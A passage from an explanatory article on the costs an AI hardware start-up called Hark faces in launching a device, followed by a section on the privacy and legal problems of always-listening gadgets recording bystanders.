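That is about a quarter of the May round. Earlier companies' spending suggests the estimate is reasonable. Essential, a phone start-up founded by Android's creator, Andy Rubin, raised about $300 million and spent more than $100 million developing its first products, Bloomberg reported in 2018. It sold fewer than 100,000 phones in its first year and closed in 2020. Fitbit, which was already successful, reported spending $54 million on research and development in 2014 and about twice that, $112 million,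 on sales and marketing.

Returns can wipe out the profit. If Hark sold 100 devices from its own website at $300 and customers returned ten that it could not resell, it would keep $27,000 and pay $15,000 for parts and assembly, leaving a profit of $120 per device made. To recover the other $105 million in the budget, Hark would have to make 875,000 devices, nearly 90 times as many as Humane sold and one-eighth of Meta's total for 2025. If customers returned 30%, the profit would halve to $60 and Hark would need to make 1.75 million.

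Selling through shops would reach more people but cost more. Assuming 10% of devices are returned, a retailer that kept a fifth of the price would cut Hark's profit per device from $120 to $66. Meta has an advantage because its partner EssilorLuxottica, in which it has invested $3.5 billion, owns thousands of opticians' shops where people can try on Meta's glasses. AT&T, which owns shares in Hark, would be an obvious retailer for a device that uses its network.

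A subscription could make up for a thin profit on the hardware, though Humane's $24 a month was one of the things buyers disliked. This budget also leaves out the cost of computing, which Hark will have to pay every time someone uses the device.

So Hark can afford to launch one device and could probably survive its failure, but it would almost certainly need to raise more money before it had a second or third on sale. Two years of the 4,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would cost $280 million. Adding one device brings the total to $460 million, before the AI researchers' pay. Hark does not need to spend as much as Meta, whose Reality Labs division, which makes its glasses and virtual-reality headsets, lost about $19 billion in 2025.

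### People who did not agree to be recorded

Adcock's phrase "a day of lost information" implies a device that takes in much of what happens around its owner, including what other people say and do. Someone who emails the owner has chosen to share what the email says, but a colleague overheard at the next table has not chosen to share anything with the owner.

Egypt Independent reports that no AI gadget has met more pushback than Meta's glasses. In August 2026, a headline on Fortune's smart devices page described people going to "extreme lengths" to avoid being filmed by what it called "pervert glasses". The venture firm a16z, which would like AI hardware to succeed, calls social acceptability "the bottleneck" because nobody wants to look as if they are recording everything.

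Defenders of such devices point out that phones can record too, and that security cameras already film people in most cities. But a person filming with a phone usually has to hold it up, so others can see it and object, while a small device that records all day gives them no such warning.

Most American states let one person in a conversation record it without telling the others, but California, where Hark is based, requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree. People recorded illegally there can sue for $5,000 per violation. The owner of a device that is always listening could break that rule several times a day without thinking about it.

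Hark could reduce the problem in several ways, all of which have drawbacks:

- A light could show when the device is recording. Meta's glasses have one, but some owners have covered or disabled it, and a stranger may not know what it means.
- The device could turn speech into text and delete the sound. That prevents anyone from replaying a voice but keeps what the person said.
- It could record only after its owner says a particular word. It would then miss the remark that nobody expected to matter, which is the main reason to have it listening.
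- It could recognise its owner's voice and ignore everyone else's, though half a conversation is often useless.

A home speaker raises the same questions about guests, children and cleaners, who may not know it is there. If it stopped listening whenever a visitor arrived, it would miss many of the conversations its owner most wanted to remember.
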